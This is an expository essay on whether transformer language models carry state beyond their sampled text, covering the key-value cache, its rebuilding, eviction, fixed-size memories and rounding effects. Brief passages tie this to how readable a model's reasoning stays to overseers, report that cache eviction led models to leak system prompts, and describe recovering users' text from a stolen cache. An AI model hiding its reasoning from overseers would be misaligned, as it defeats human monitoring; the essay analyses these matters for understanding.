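# Cached activations, filler tokens and latent reasoning as state beyond the sampled text

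## How a language model generates text, and what counts as state

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or word fragment, that could come next. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Chatbots and coding agents produce their output this way. The network's weights, which are numbers set during training, stay the same from one step to the next, so any difference between steps must come from something else. The obvious source is the text, which has grown by a token. The network also computes many numbers that never appear in the text, and many of them stay in the computer's memory during generation. Whether these numbers carry forward anything that the text does not, and whether the network processes them further,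 is partly an engineering question and partly a question about what kind of system a language model is.

### One generation step

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. These are stacks of layers in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) describes text generation from a control engineer's perspective, using GPT-2-small as the reference case. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it is small enough for its figures to be easy to follow. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a", an example from the blogger nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, and that each word is one token.

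The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers, from a table learned in training. It then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the token's embedding. At this point the vector for "a" would be the same in any other text with "a" in third place, so it contains no information about Fido.

The embeddings then go up through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward part expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in and leave the original in the sum:

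vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state, and a position's hidden states from the bottom layer to the top make up its residual stream. The name "hidden state" doesn't imply that these vectors are state in the engineer's sense.

In attention, the layer multiplies the hidden state at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "a", it takes the dot product of the query at "a" with the keys at "Fido", "is" and "a" (multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results), which gives one score per position. It scales the scores and turns them into positive weights that sum to one, then uses these weights to add up the values. If the weights were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the result would be 0.7 times the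 value at "Fido", plus 0.1 times the value at "is", plus 0.2 times the value at "a". GPT-2-small does this in 12 parallel units per layer, called heads, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers.

The blend can contain different information at different layers. In the first layer, as nostalgebraist explains, the keys and values come from single words in isolation, so the position of "a" can pick up little more than that "Fido" occurred earlier. In higher layers, the keys and values come from hidden states that have already taken in their own context. A mask gives every later position a weight of zero, so the position of "is" never draws on "a". Adding words to the end of a text therefore leaves the hidden states at all earlier positions unchanged, as Pakniyat proves, so a program can keep old keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of computing them again.

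After the top layer only the vector at the last position matters for the next word. The model multiplies it by one more matrix and gets 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If z_j is the score of token j, then

probability of token j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. With only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature moves them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so low temperatures favour the leading token. Sampling means drawing one token at random with these probabilities. A program can also take the top-scoring token every time, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and other textbooks call greedy decoding.

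Suppose the draw gives "dog". The program appends it, the text becomes "Fido is a dog", and the next step begins by looking up "dog" in the embedding table. That step doesn't use the other 50,256 scores or the top-layer vector that produced them. This discards a lot of information, since one choice among 50,257 options carries at most about 15.6 bits, while the vector has 768 numbers.

When text already exists, as with a user's question, the model doesn't have to wait for each token to be sampled. It can process all positions at once, layer by layer, which is called prompt processing. Up to rounding, this gives the same hidden states as processing the positions one at a time, a point nostalgebraist stresses because training relies on it. The model learns by processing positions in parallel, even though it later generates text one token at a time.

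A model with twelve layers can do only a limited amount of work on each token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that the largest current models have around 100 layers, and a hard problem may need more successive operations than that. Models work around this limit by writing out intermediate results before the answer, which is called chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to working on a scratchpad. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it writes 408. The generation step is the same as before, but "340" is now in the text, so it enters at the bottom layer and passes through all the others.

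Opaque serial depth measures how much a model can do between such written steps. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no human-readable intermediate result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) introduced the measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. If sampled tokens count as readable and hidden states do not, a standard transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A longer chain of thought adds to the total computation but does not change this depth.

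### State, feedback and error correction

People who argue about whether language models have memory or feedback often use those words loosely, though systems theory has had stricter definitions for decades. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. In Kalman's Newtonian example, the present positions and momenta of some particles, together with the forces that will act on them, determine their motion, regardless of how they reached those positions. Chen, in the lecture slides *ME547*, defines the opposite case, a memoryless system, as one whose present output depends only on its present input.

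Here, state means any information that, together with future inputs, determines a system's future behaviour or the probabilities of that behaviour. The definition includes probabilities because a language model samples its tokens at random, so its state can determine only how likely each continuation is. Kalman also required state to be the least such information, but this definition drops that requirement because a record with redundant parts can still determine the behaviour or its probabilities.

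The text meets this definition. With the weights and the sampling rule fixed, the current text (or as much of it as fits in the model's window, 1,024 tokens for GPT-2-small) determines the probabilities of everything that can follow. Pakniyat formalizes this by treating generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present one. Under greedy decoding, if the same full window of text comes up twice, everything after it repeats too. This must eventually happen because the number of possible windows is finite. Pakniyat offers this result as an explanation of why greedy decoding gets stuck in repetitive loops. It is at most a partial explanation, because the number of possible windows exceeds 50,257 to the power of 1,024, and a model could go that many steps without repeating itself and still satisfy the theorem.

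Pakniyat also proves that the cached keys and values are a state of the same system. A system can have several adequate records of its past, because the definition of state does not specify where the information is stored or in what form. Proving that the cache is a state therefore does not settle whether it holds anything that the text does not already determine.

Feedback is a different property from state. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook by Åström and Murray, defines feedback as a connection between two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other, and calls this arrangement a closed loop. The bath has state but no feedback as long as the taps run regardless of the water level. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker has feedback, even though the loop has no goal. The speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder and enters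 again, until it becomes a howl.

A thermostat has a more specific kind of loop, called error-correcting feedback, in which a measured departure from a target causes changes that reduce the departure. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating to reduce the difference. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early text of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) complained that engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input, as in an amplifier. In the narrow sense, the margin of error relative to a goal controls what the machine does, as in a torpedo that seeks its target. A system with error-correcting feedback has a loop, and a loop between dynamical systems involves state, but a system can have state without a loop, or a loop that doesn't correct errors.

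A model generating text has at least one loop, because each sampled token goes back into the bottom of the network as input. This is feedback in the broad sense, which doesn't require anything to measure an error. It is also recurrence, which means feeding the result of a computation back through the same weights for further processing. Storage alone is not recurrence. If an attention head in layer 9 reads a value stored at an earlier position, information has passed from one step to another, but it enters the new position at layer 9 and moves up from there. Layers 1 to 8 don't process it at that position, as they would if it came back as a token.

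### What else might pass from step to step

For any suspected channel, we therefore need to find out whether it carries something besides the sampled token from one generation step to the next, and whether what it carries returns for further processing. Popular accounts differ because they address different questions of these two. Astral Codex Ten describes text as a bottleneck, where some hundred layers of processing have to be squeezed into words before more processing can start. An unsigned essay, *There are two distinct information highways in the transformer architecture*, describes a second route alongside the residual stream, through which keys and values make earlier internal states available to later positions. Both accounts can be right about an ordinary transformer if only text gets back to the bottom layer but later steps also use other information. The essay also distinguishes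 what the architecture permits from what models do with it, and says that only experiments on trained models can settle the latter.

Four candidates for state beyond the sampled text come up repeatedly. The key-value cache stores vectors for every layer and past position, which later positions use through attention. A reader learns nothing about the problem from filler tokens, such as rows of dots or counting numbers, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Some experimental models feed a hidden state back in as input, either in place of a sampled token (continuous thought) or together with one (latent feedback). Models with looped layers run the same layers several times before producing a token.

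The cache and filler tokens need no change to an ordinary transformer, whereas feeding hidden states back and looping layers both change how the network runs. Such changes no longer seem confined to research prototypes. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (September 2026) describes a method that leaves less of a model's reasoning visible. Many commentators took the method to be looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist replied, in a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote, that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

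The answer also matters for whether a language model has goals. Some accounts define goals by a system's history, so that an organ's purpose is whatever natural selection favoured it for, and a model's goal is whatever its training rewarded. Other accounts consider only what the system is doing now. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal to direct it, so a torpedo assembled by accident would count as purposeful as long as signals from the target steered it. Someone who applies this second view to a language model has to say what information is fed back, which parts of the system it passes through, and where it is compared with the target. If only the sampled text is fed back, the whole loop passes through words that a person can read and alter before the next step, but if hidden vectors are fed back too, some of the steering could happen where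 no reader of the text would find it.

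## The key-value cache: memory that can be rebuilt from the text

At each generation step, the network starts from the token that the program has just sampled and the much larger key-value cache. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion weights, the cache grows by 136 kilobytes with every token, whereas about 18 bits are enough to identify the token. Despite the cache's size, the text and the weights together determine what is in it, so a program can delete it and compute it again.

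### What each step writes

In the simplest form, which *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives, one head's key and value for a position are

key = W_K · h

value = W_V · h

where h is the hidden state entering the layer at that position, and W_K and W_V are the learned matrices. Actual models add a few steps. GPT-2-small normalizes h first and adds a constant vector to each product, and many newer models also rotate the key by angles that depend on its position. None of these steps involves chance, so the same hidden state at the same position always gives the same key and value.

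Suppose the text is "Fido is a" and the model has just sampled "dog". The cache already holds keys and values for the first three words at all 12 layers. The program looks up the embedding of "dog", and layer 1 computes a query, a key and a value from it and adds the key and value to the cache. After layer 1's attention and feed-forward parts have run, layer 2 does the same with its own part of the cache. By the end of layer 12, each of the model's 144 heads has added a key and a value of 64 numbers each, for a total of 18,432 new numbers for one word. The program doesn't keep the query, because no later step needs it. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, the attention output at a position depends on the keys and values of every position so far, but only on that position's own query.

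Adding "dog" leaves the entries for "Fido", "is" and "a" unchanged, a property that Pakniyat calls causal prefix invariance. The proof goes layer by layer. Each word's embedding depends only on the word and its position, so adding "dog" can't change the embeddings of the earlier words. Suppose that the hidden states entering any given layer at the three earlier positions are the same with and without "dog". Their queries, keys and values are then the same too. The mask gives "dog" a weight of zero at those positions, so the attention output there doesn't change, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. The hidden states entering the next layer are therefore also the same, and the same argument applies to every layer above. The proof would fail if earlier positions could attend to later ones, because each new word could then change the entries of all the words before it.

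Pakniyat then writes the whole generation step as two functions:

next cache = φ(current cache, new token)

next scores = η(current cache, new token)

In the example, the current cache covers "Fido is a", the new token is "dog", and the scores are for the possible fifth words. The function φ appends the new keys and values, and η carries the new token up through the layers. Neither function takes the older text as input. The cache qualifies as a state because a program could delete "Fido is a" from memory, keep the cache and the word "dog", and go on writing with the same probabilities.

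Both functions are deterministic. In standard sampling, randomness affects only which token is chosen. If the model draws "dog" in one run, and in another run a person types "dog" after the same three words, the two caches are identical, so the cache holds no record of the draw beyond the token itself.

### Deleting the cache and computing it again

Because φ is deterministic, anyone with the text and the weights can start from an empty cache and apply it once per token:

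cache for "Fido is a" = φ(φ(φ(empty, "Fido"), "is"), "a")

Prompt processing gets the same result faster by handling all three positions at once. Either way, the program needs the same weights and the whole text, so neither method works if it has dropped early tokens to save memory.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six small models from four families, with 135 million to 4 billion weights. They asked each model to explain why the sky is blue and had it generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once without. The run without the cache reprocessed the entire text at every step. Both runs always took the top-scoring token, so chance played no part. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

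They also checked the cache entries one by one. While a model processed a 24-token text, they recorded the hidden state entering each layer, multiplied it by that layer's matrices and compared the result with the stored keys and values. The two matched exactly in every layer with ordinary attention. The keys differed in 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, which attend only to a window of recent positions and number positions differently. In *AnchorKV*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this error by also saving each token's four-byte position number.

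In another test, Qasim and colleagues ran one model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and copied its hidden states at a chosen layer into a run on "What language is spoken in France?". The second run then answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities of the first, whichever layer they chose. They take this as evidence that only the residual stream carries information. But the design guarantees the result, because once every vector entering a layer comes from the Australian question, the layers above can only finish that computation. Like the other two experiments, the test confirms that the code correctly implements the equations. The case that the cache can be rebuilt rests mainly on the equations themselves, which apply to large and small models alike.

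On real hardware, generating text with a cache can give slightly different numbers from generating it without one, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the two methods add them in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using three models with 2 to 7 billion weights. They report that the two texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs in 16-bit arithmetic, but that no token changed in the more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

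The figure for 16-bit arithmetic is doubtful, because the two procedures probably differed in something besides rounding. Most pairs in the main experiment already differed at the first generated token, but rounding changed only about 1% of tokens in the paper's controlled comparison. The 1% figure is more plausible, and it is consistent with the identical outputs that Qasim and colleagues found. Their six runs totalled 180 tokens, so one would expect only about two changes, and finding none is not surprising.

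Li and colleagues tested the effect of ordering more directly. When they split the same text into different chunks for processing, some of the model's scores changed by as much as 1.25, enough to multiply one token's odds against another by about 3.5. When they rebuilt a cache with the original chunks and order of operations, the scores didn't change. The text and the weights therefore determine the cache only if the order of the arithmetic is also fixed. A cache can contain a small trace of how the hardware scheduled its work, which is not in the text. This trace is extra state and occasionally changes a word, but because it comes from the scheduling, the model couldn't use it to store a conclusion or a plan.

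### How little a program can store

The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. For each token, Gemma 3 4B stores a key and a value at each of 34 layers, in 4 heads, with 256 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes

This is the 136 kilobytes mentioned above. It would be twice as much if Gemma's 8 query heads didn't share keys and values in pairs, a common way to shrink the cache. The vocabulary has roughly 262,000 tokens, so about 18 bits are enough to identify any one of them (2 to the power of 18 is 262,144). A token's cache entry is therefore some 62,000 times larger than the token itself. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 139 megabytes and the list of tokens a little over 2 kilobytes.

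Given the earlier text, each token in the vocabulary leads to one particular block of 139,264 bytes, so only about 262,000 different blocks can come next, which is very few for that much space. Pakniyat describes the cache as a "minimal sufficient statistic", meaning the smallest summary of the past that still determines what follows. The proof shows only that the cache is sufficient, and in terms of storage the cache is very far from minimal.

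Qasim and colleagues propose a middle course called KV-Direct. Instead of the full cache, a program would save one hidden state per token and compute the keys and values for all layers from it when needed. In Gemma 3 4B, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers and takes up 5,120 bytes, about one twenty-seventh of the token's full cache entry. The researchers also report that computing keys and values this way can be faster than reading them from memory. For 500 tokens, it took 20 to 30 percent as long.

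The claims about size and speed are inconsistent, because each layer needs its own hidden state. A vector saved at layer 20 gives that layer's keys and values after one multiplication by each matrix. Getting those of layer 21 requires running all of layer 20 again, including attention over all the earlier positions, and getting those of layer 34 requires running 14 layers again. The saved vector can't be used directly to compute the keys and values of layers 1 to 19, because the computation only runs upwards, yet the next token needs them as soon as it enters the network. The test with the Australian question couldn't reveal this problem because it checked only the answer to a finished prompt, not the words that would come after it.

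To rebuild every layer by running the network forwards, a program must start from the bottom hidden state, which is the token's embedding. Gemma encodes position later, when it rotates the keys, so a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and the program can look it up in a table. Saving the embedding takes 5,120 bytes per token, while the token's ID takes 18 bits and holds the same information. A program that saves one vector per token is in effect saving the text and recomputing the cache from it.

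*AnchorKV* reports errors in all 34 tests where errors were possible when a saved vector was used for other layers without running the layers in between. Running those layers again removed all the errors, but with a text of 32,768 tokens, Gemma 3 4B took 17.0 seconds to rebuild the cache from one vector per token, compared with 18.7 seconds to process the text from scratch. Saving a vector for every layer would avoid the rerun, but the 34 vectors for each token would take up 170 kilobytes, more than the cache they replace.

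Li and colleagues therefore suggest saving vectors at only some layers. In a model with eight layers, a program might save the vectors entering layers 1 and 5. It could then get the keys and values for those two layers directly from the saved vectors, but would have to run six layers again to get the rest. Saving vectors at more layers leaves fewer layers to run again, and the rebuilt cache is the same in every case.

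### Information and finished computation

The cache almost never loses information about the text, even though attention blends many vectors into one and normalization discards each vector's overall scale. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove that two different texts lead to different hidden states at the last position for practically any weights a model could have.

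The proof treats the distance between two texts' final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because transformers consist of smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have zero probability of being in it. It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct a model that gives the two texts different final hidden states. The proof also shows that gradient descent, starting from random weights, can't move them into the thin set. Someone could build exceptions on purpose. For instance, if two tokens had exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other would not change any hidden state.

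The authors then looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of final hidden states from 100,000 texts, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and public code, and found none. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from one layer's hidden states. It tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that a similar search works on stored keys and values, and treats this as a privacy risk because anyone who obtains a user's cache may be able to read the user's text.

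Coarse rounding can break the correspondence between text and cache. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits per value, but a modest number at 4 bits. Outside such cases, the text and the cache determine each other. They contain the same information, so we can't tell which is the model's real memory by counting bits.

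Many people conclude that the cache is only an optimization. Pakniyat notes that machine learning papers routinely treat it as one, and Qasim and colleagues call it "a computational shortcut, not an information store". A good argument for this view is that a company could erase the cache after every token and, apart from rounding, users would notice only slower answers. If two systems would write the same words in every situation, it seems odd to say that only one of them has a memory. On this view, the model has no past beyond the text, and it might as well be reading that text for the first time at every step.

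But two records can contain the same information even though one takes more work to use than the other. Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account, doesn't capture this difference because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted coded message. By Shannon's measure, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded message, since a reader with enough computing power could break the code. For anyone who can't break it, the coded message is close to useless.

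They therefore define information relative to what a reader can do. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader, Y the thing to predict and X the record at hand. Then

usable information from X about Y = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V is the average surprise, −log of the probability given to the true answer, under the best method in V. The first term is the surprise without the record, and the second is the surprise with it. If V contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's measure.

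A simple example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a string has 100 random binary digits, and let Y be whether the number of ones is odd or even. The string determines Y, so by Shannon's measure it holds one bit of information about Y. But a reader who can look at only one digit can't guess Y better than chance, so the usable information is zero. If someone counts the ones and adds a digit to the end of the string, 0 for even or 1 for odd, the reader can look at that digit and get the answer. The usable information rises to one bit, while Shannon's measure stays at one bit because the extra digit follows from the others. Counting the ones created no new information, a point *Data Checklist* (2024) makes about computation in general, but it made the existing information easier to use.

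Like the string with the extra digit, the cache stores finished results. It holds what the lower layers have computed about earlier words, and a head at a new position can retrieve this with a dot product and a weighted sum. This saves a lot of time. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B took about 0.14 seconds to produce its next token after a text of 32,768 tokens when the cache was ready, and between 12.6 and 17 seconds when the program first had to rebuild the cache from saved vectors.

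For the network as a whole, the cache and the text are equally usable, because running the network from the beginning of the text gives the same probabilities and only takes longer. For the computation at a single new position, the cache is more usable. A head in layer 9 can compare its query with the keys at earlier positions, but it can't run layers 1 to 8 at those positions. If it had only the embeddings of the earlier words, it would lack everything those layers had computed.

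The runs without a cache don't contradict this. When Qasim and colleagues switched the cache off, the program discarded the keys and values of earlier positions after each token, and the network recomputed them for the next. The newest position still drew on them at every step. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work without storing these vectors between steps, but not that it can compute a new position without them.

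## When the running state cannot be rebuilt from the remaining text

A program can rebuild the cache if it still has the whole text and the network wrote every entry in the usual way. But many programs drop old entries to save memory, some models have layers with a fixed-size memory, and some methods change entries after the network writes them. In these cases, the remaining text no longer determines what the model will do next. The full transcript, from the first token, usually still does if the program also repeats whatever it did to the cache.

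### Transformers as recurrent networks

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks. A layer of such a network takes the current token's vector and a state from the previous step, and produces an output and a new state:

output, new state = f(input, old state)

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer layer fits the same equation. Its state is the table of keys and values, which gains a row with every token, whereas the older networks had a single fixed-size vector. The comparison applies only to storage, since the table isn't fed back into the bottom of the network.

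A transformer viewed as a recurrent network has a growing state, and a program can stop the growth by capping the table at k rows. Once the table is full, each new row replaces an old one, which engineers call eviction. The simplest policy drops the oldest row. Oren and colleagues' TOVA policy drops the row that received the least attention at the current step. Under either policy, as *MomentKV* (2026) explains, the remaining rows take over the dropped row's share of the attention. If "Fido", "is" and "a" had weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and the program evicts "Fido", the other two weights rise to 0.33 and 0.67.

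How much the missing rows matter depends on the task. With texts of 4,096 tokens, Oren and colleagues found that models predicted the next word of a book almost as well with an eighth of the rows, but needed half of them to answer questions about details in scientific papers. When a model wrote stories with only 256 rows, GPT-4 preferred the uncapped model's story in 47% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the limit was 1,024 rows.

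Qasim and colleagues got a much worse result with two small models. They tried five eviction policies, including TOVA, and even when the cache kept 384 of 512 tokens, at most 28% of the generated tokens matched those generated with the full cache. But matching tokens is a strict test, because one early difference changes the text that follows, and a different text can be just as good.

Eviction can also remove information the user or developer was relying on. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that models under eviction followed instructions less reliably and leaked their system prompts, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation. It proposes exempting chosen entries from eviction, because the policies don't reliably keep the ones that matter.

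### What a dropped token leaves behind

Evicting a token's cache entries doesn't remove all the information the model took from that token. Suppose a two-layer model processes "red door opened", and one number in each vector represents colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for neither). For simplicity, each value vector equals the hidden state entering the layer, and the model has no feed-forward parts.

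In layer 1, the position of "door" attends equally to "red" and itself, so it receives a colour number of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The layer adds this to the existing 0. The hidden state of "door" therefore enters layer 2 with a colour of 0.5, and the cache stores that number in the layer-2 value for "door".

The program then evicts the entries for "red" from both layers and processes "opened". In layer 1, "opened" receives no colour information, because the layer-1 value for "door" was computed from the bare word. In layer 2, "opened" gives "door" a weight of 0.8 and receives a colour signal of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model can therefore still use the fact that the door is red, although the word "red" and its cache entries are gone.

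If the program instead discards the cache and recomputes it from "door opened", the colour at "door" is 0 in both layers and the fact is lost. If the first word had been "blue" and the program had kept the cache, "opened" would have received −0.4. Two runs with the same remaining text can therefore continue differently, so the remaining text isn't a state of this system. The surviving cache entries are a state, and so is the full transcript if the program evicts the same entries at the same points on the second run.

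Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, observed this effect in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the model the sentence "My name is" followed by a family name, then a document and a request to repeat the name. They saved only the cache entries for the document and the request, and inserted them into a new prompt whose text never gave the name. For 35 of 100 names, the model produced the right one in at least one of three attempts. When they left the name out of the first prompt as well, the model never produced the right name. The request made the model more likely to carry the name forward into the saved entries, so the rate would probably be lower for a fact that nobody had asked about.

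Sliding-window layers produce the same effect by design. Such a layer lets each position attend only to the most recent w positions, in training as well as in use, so the program can drop older entries without changing the output. Information still travels further than the window, because each layer after the first extends the reach by another w − 1 positions. With a window of two, "opened" can't attend to "red", but in layer 2 it can pick up the colour from "door", which attended to "red" in layer 1. A program that recomputes the cache from only the last w tokens will therefore get wrong values.

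Even with the full transcript, a program can rebuild the state only if it applies the model's attention windows correctly. Qasim and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B, which has mostly windowed layers, without a cache and without enforcing the windows. Its accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing, because leaving out the windows changed the model's computation even though the transcript was complete.

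### Memories of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the growing table with a memory that stays the same size however long the text gets. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that if a layer scores a query against a key by a plain dot product of transformed vectors, without the exponential in ordinary attention, it can add up all the key-value products in advance:

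S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the key and value of token t, and S is a matrix with a row for each number in the key and a column for each number in the value. To use this memory, the layer multiplies S by a query. It also keeps a running sum of the keys and divides the result by the dot product of the query and that sum. The following example omits this division.

If each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number, the memory S is also a pair of numbers. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under the key (0, 1) gives S = (5, 3). The query (1, 0) returns 1 × 5 + 0 × 3 = 5, the value stored under that key. A third token then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. This adds (6, 8), so S becomes (11, 11) and the query (1, 0) now returns 11. The 5 is still part of the sum, but it can't be recovered from S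 alone, because a single token with the key (1, 1) and the value 11 would have left the same memory.

A plain sum also handles updates badly. If the text says that a price is 5 and later that it is 9, storing both under (1, 0) makes the query return 14. DeltaNet, one of the designs that *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares, therefore stores only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. In its simplest form, for keys of length one, the rule is

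S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t (v_t − S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

Starting again from (5, 3), the memory returns 5 for (1, 0), so the rule adds 4 and the result is (9, 3). The query now returns 9, and the old price can't be recovered from the memory, because a run in which the price was first 2 would end with the same memory. Other designs shrink the whole memory a little at each step. With a factor of 0.9, an item keeps only about half a percent of its strength after 50 tokens. The state-space layers in models such as Mamba-2 work similarly, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) goes further by letting a layer control erasing and writing separately.

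Anyone with the full transcript can rebuild such a memory by running the model from the first token, because the updates are deterministic. The last few thousand tokens may not be enough, since the memory can still contain traces of earlier ones. Recovering the text from the memory is not always possible, because a memory of fixed size and precision has a finite number of possible states. Once there are more possible texts than states, some texts must produce the same state.

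Fixed-size memories now appear mostly in hybrids, which also have some ordinary attention layers. Kimi Linear, released in 2025, has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) uses the same pattern. *Gated DeltaNet-2* tests its method in a model with 31.6 billion weights modeled on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has a few full-attention layers and a larger number of recurrent ones. The full-attention layers in a hybrid keep an entry for every token, so a detail that has blurred in a fixed-size memory may still be available in those layers. Developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish their layer designs, so outsiders don't know how many of those models have windowed or fixed-size layers.

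### Caches that no text would produce

Text can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible caches, so almost any change to the numbers in a cache gives one that no text could produce.

Some memory-saving methods make such changes as a side effect. Instead of dropping a row, a program can merge it into one that stays. This keeps some of the merged row's content but, according to *ResKV* (2026), corrupts the row that stays, which the model might have needed unchanged.

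Programs that reuse cached documents produce a similar mismatch. When a prompt contains two documents, the cache entries for the second normally depend on the first. Ikeda and colleagues tested a faster method that computes each document's entries separately, then joins them with corrected positions. The score stayed at 0.42 on questions about a single paper but fell from 0.80 to 0.50 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The prompt text was the same with both methods, so the loss came from the entries. The loss shrank somewhat when the researchers removed irrelevant documents.

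In other systems, changing the cache is the purpose. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, attached a second, smaller network to a language model. Each time the model finishes a line of reasoning, this network rewrites the cache entries for that line, along with the 32 earlier entries that the line attended to most. It adds a correction to each key and value:

new value = old value + gate × correction

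The gate is a learned number between 0 and 1. The second network has no mask, so an early word's entry can change in response to a later word, which never happens in an ordinary transformer. Oomerjee and colleagues trained this network to improve the model's prediction of the next line. It learned to change the values, which are what later positions retrieve, and barely changed the keys, which those positions use to find them. With a model of one billion weights, accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 38.0% to 44.6%. With eight billion weights, the gains were mostly smaller, for example from 70.3% to 71.9% on school mathematics.

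Running both networks over the transcript, with rewrites at the same line breaks, would reproduce the rewritten cache, but running the language model alone would not. The transcript is therefore still a state of the combined system, even though the language model alone would not compute the rewritten cache from any text.

In prefix tuning, developers train a cache directly. They place a block of keys and values ahead of every prompt and adjust the numbers by gradient descent until the model does a task well. No one could rebuild a deleted block from a transcript, because its values came from training data. But the block is the same in every run and doesn't change during generation, so it works like a few extra weights and carries no information about the current run from one step to the next.

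### Rounding, batching and other people's requests

Even an untouched cache can differ slightly from a recomputed one, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order of such sums varies because servers process many users' requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in supposedly deterministic output to this practice. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the program splits up its sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the word a user gets, without revealing anything about what those people wrote.

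Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how a small numerical difference can change which word a model picks. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The researchers also ran a reasoning model with seven billion weights on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, its accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

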